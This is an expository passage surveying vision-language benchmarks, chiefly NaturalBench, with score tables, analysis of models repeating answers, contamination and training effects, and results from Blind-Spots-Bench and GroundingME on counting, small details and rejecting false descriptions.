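NaturalBench applies Winoground's design to questions. Each item has two photographs and two questions, and the right answer to each question changes with the photograph. A typical question is "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" The makers of *NaturalBench* built the items in four steps:

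1. They searched collections of captioned photographs for two image-caption pairs that CLIP and similar models matched wrongly.
2. Annotators discarded pairs in which one caption fitted both photographs.
3. ChatGPT read the two captions and wrote questions whose answers differed between the photographs.
4. Two annotators answered each question, and the makers kept it only if both gave the correct answer.

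The English part has 1,900 items, each with four combinations of photograph and question, for 7,600 in total. A model answers each combination separately and gets an item right only if all four answers are right, so guessing scores 6.25%. Three people who had not built the test provided the human baseline.

The makers also checked whether a model could do well without the photographs. They trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers in half of the test, without images, and it scored no better than chance on the other half. When trained the same way on six popular tests of visual question answering, GPT-3.5 scored well above chance.

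| Model | Single answers | Same question, both photographs | Same photograph, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4V | 75.0 | 52.5 | 56.1 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
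| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.25 |

Models do worse when the question stays the same and the photograph changes, because they tend to repeat their answer. The single-answer scores give a rough measure of this habit. GPT-4V gets 75% of single answers right, so if its errors were independent, it would get all four answers right on 0.75⁴ = 31.6% of items. Its actual score is 26.2%. Repeating an answer would lower the score in this way, because it gets exactly one of the two photographs wrong and so spreads the errors over many items. For o3 the same calculation gives 55.0%, almost exactly its actual score, so repeated answers seem to lower its score much less.

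### A threshold for each item

*NaturalBench* also measured how much models would gain without this habit. For each item, it adjusted the threshold on the model's probabilities for the two possible answers so that the model gave each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's score rose from 40.5 to 75.6 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 14.4 to 49.7.

Part of the rise comes from an easier rule. With the adjustment, a model only has to rank the two combinations where an answer is right above the two where it is wrong. This is the same condition as Winoground's group score, so the chance level rises from 6.25 to 16.67. Corrected for chance, GPT-4o still goes from 36.5 to 70.7 and LLaVA-1.5 from 8.7 to 39.6. These gains are large, so both models have information about the photographs that does not show in the ordinary answers people get when they ask a single question about a single photograph.

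Some small models from 2026 still ignore the image. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B was 49.0% accurate and had an average recall of exactly 50%, the result a model gets by giving the same answer to every yes-or-no question. Gemini 3 Flash was 67.0% accurate.

The newest NaturalBench scores are for small open models. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a paper mainly about pathology images, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 585 of the items, and the model got all four answers right on 30.3%. Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model of similar size, got 29.1% on the full test. The item sets differ, but the scores suggest little progress among models of this size.

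NaturalBench tests more than composition. Its makers tagged the questions with 27 skills, including recognising objects, counting, comparing and knowing facts about the world. Models had more trouble judging orientation than judging whether things are near each other. o3's score of 55.1 therefore shows that the model often makes visual mistakes that people avoid, but not that it fails to combine the meanings of words.

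### What a high score proves

Winoground's answers have been public since 2022, so GPT-4.1, released three years later, could have been trained on some of them. Nobody has shown that it was, and because it fails 121 items, it is unlikely to have simply memorised the test.

Practice on similar items can raise scores without any leaked answers. *NaturalBench* reports that training on half of its items raised scores on the other half by 9 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 points for GPT-4o. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* found 406 images in both the training and test parts of the published split, and removed the affected test pairs before running its own experiments.

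In those experiments, a small amount of ordinary training, on 1,886 pairs, raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 30.3 to 38.9, roughly GPT-4o's level on the full test. A training objective that rewarded the model for favouring an answer more on the photograph where it was true raised the score to 39.8. A lab that trained a model on many items in this format could therefore raise the model's score by several points, and it would be hard to tell how much of the gain carried over to ordinary use.

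Winoground's human score of 85.5 is a reasonable comparison for GPT-4.1, because the crowdworkers and the model both judged each image-caption pair alone. It is probably too low a target for models tested by forced choice, such as GPT-4V, which saw the options side by side.

Faulty items also limit the highest possible score, but they don't explain all of GPT-4.1's failures. Even if it failed every item that Diwan and colleagues tagged as ambiguous or visually difficult, at least 37 of its 121 failures would be on other items. A score in the high eighties would be harder to interpret, because ambiguous items could account for most of the errors.

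### Which failures remain

Two newer tests suggest that counting, small details and rejecting false descriptions now cause more trouble than relations between objects.

For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), each student on a graduate AI course proposed questions in October 2025 that looked easy for people but that leading models got wrong. The finished test has 235 questions, about 43 of which require a model to answer in words about an image. Each model answered those questions four times.

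| Model | Image questions right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 |

The standard errors are six to seven points, so the test cannot rank the top three models. The large gains from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro are partly due to the students picking questions that the models of October 2025 failed, which lowers those models' scores in particular.

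The models were persistently weak at counting things in a picture. The best model got 57% on the 21 counting questions, and many got 30% to 40%. On six questions about recognising attributes and patterns, the best score was 42%. These are mostly errors of perception, which a model could make even if it combined words perfectly. Santelmo and colleagues did not test people, so the size of the gap between models and people is unknown.

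*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the one object that a description picks out. The model draws a box, which counts as right if the area it shares with the correct box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The pictures are crowded, typically with at least seven objects of the same kind, and half of the descriptions are 40 words or longer. The best of 25 models, Qwen3-VL-235B, got 45.1% of the 1,005 items right without reasoning first.

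The results by category show how well models handle relations, apart from other difficulties such as counting. Qwen3-VL-235B found 62.7% of objects described by their relation to something else, but only 36.7% of those it had to find by counting. The version that reasons before answering averaged 74.5% on these two categories, up from 49.7% without reasoning. On tiny or partly hidden objects, it scored 43.3%, compared with 54.0% without reasoning. Reasoning seems to help a model work out a complicated description but not see a small object.

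Models did worst on descriptions that matched nothing in the picture, which they should have rejected. Without reasoning, most models got 0% on these items. In one example, the description mentioned a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the child in the photograph wore short sleeves and blue shorts. In one attempt, Qwen3-VL-235B noted both differences, reasoned that the description might be mistaken, and drew a box around the child anyway.

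Of these failures, this is the closest to a failure of composition, because the model accepts an object that fits only part of the description. But the child example suggests that the model has a habit of always giving an answer, which training can change. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of true and false descriptions, and its score on the rejection items rose from 0% to as much as 27.9%. The training also made it worse at finding objects that were there, and its score on the rest of the test fell from 38.8% to 33.0% at best.
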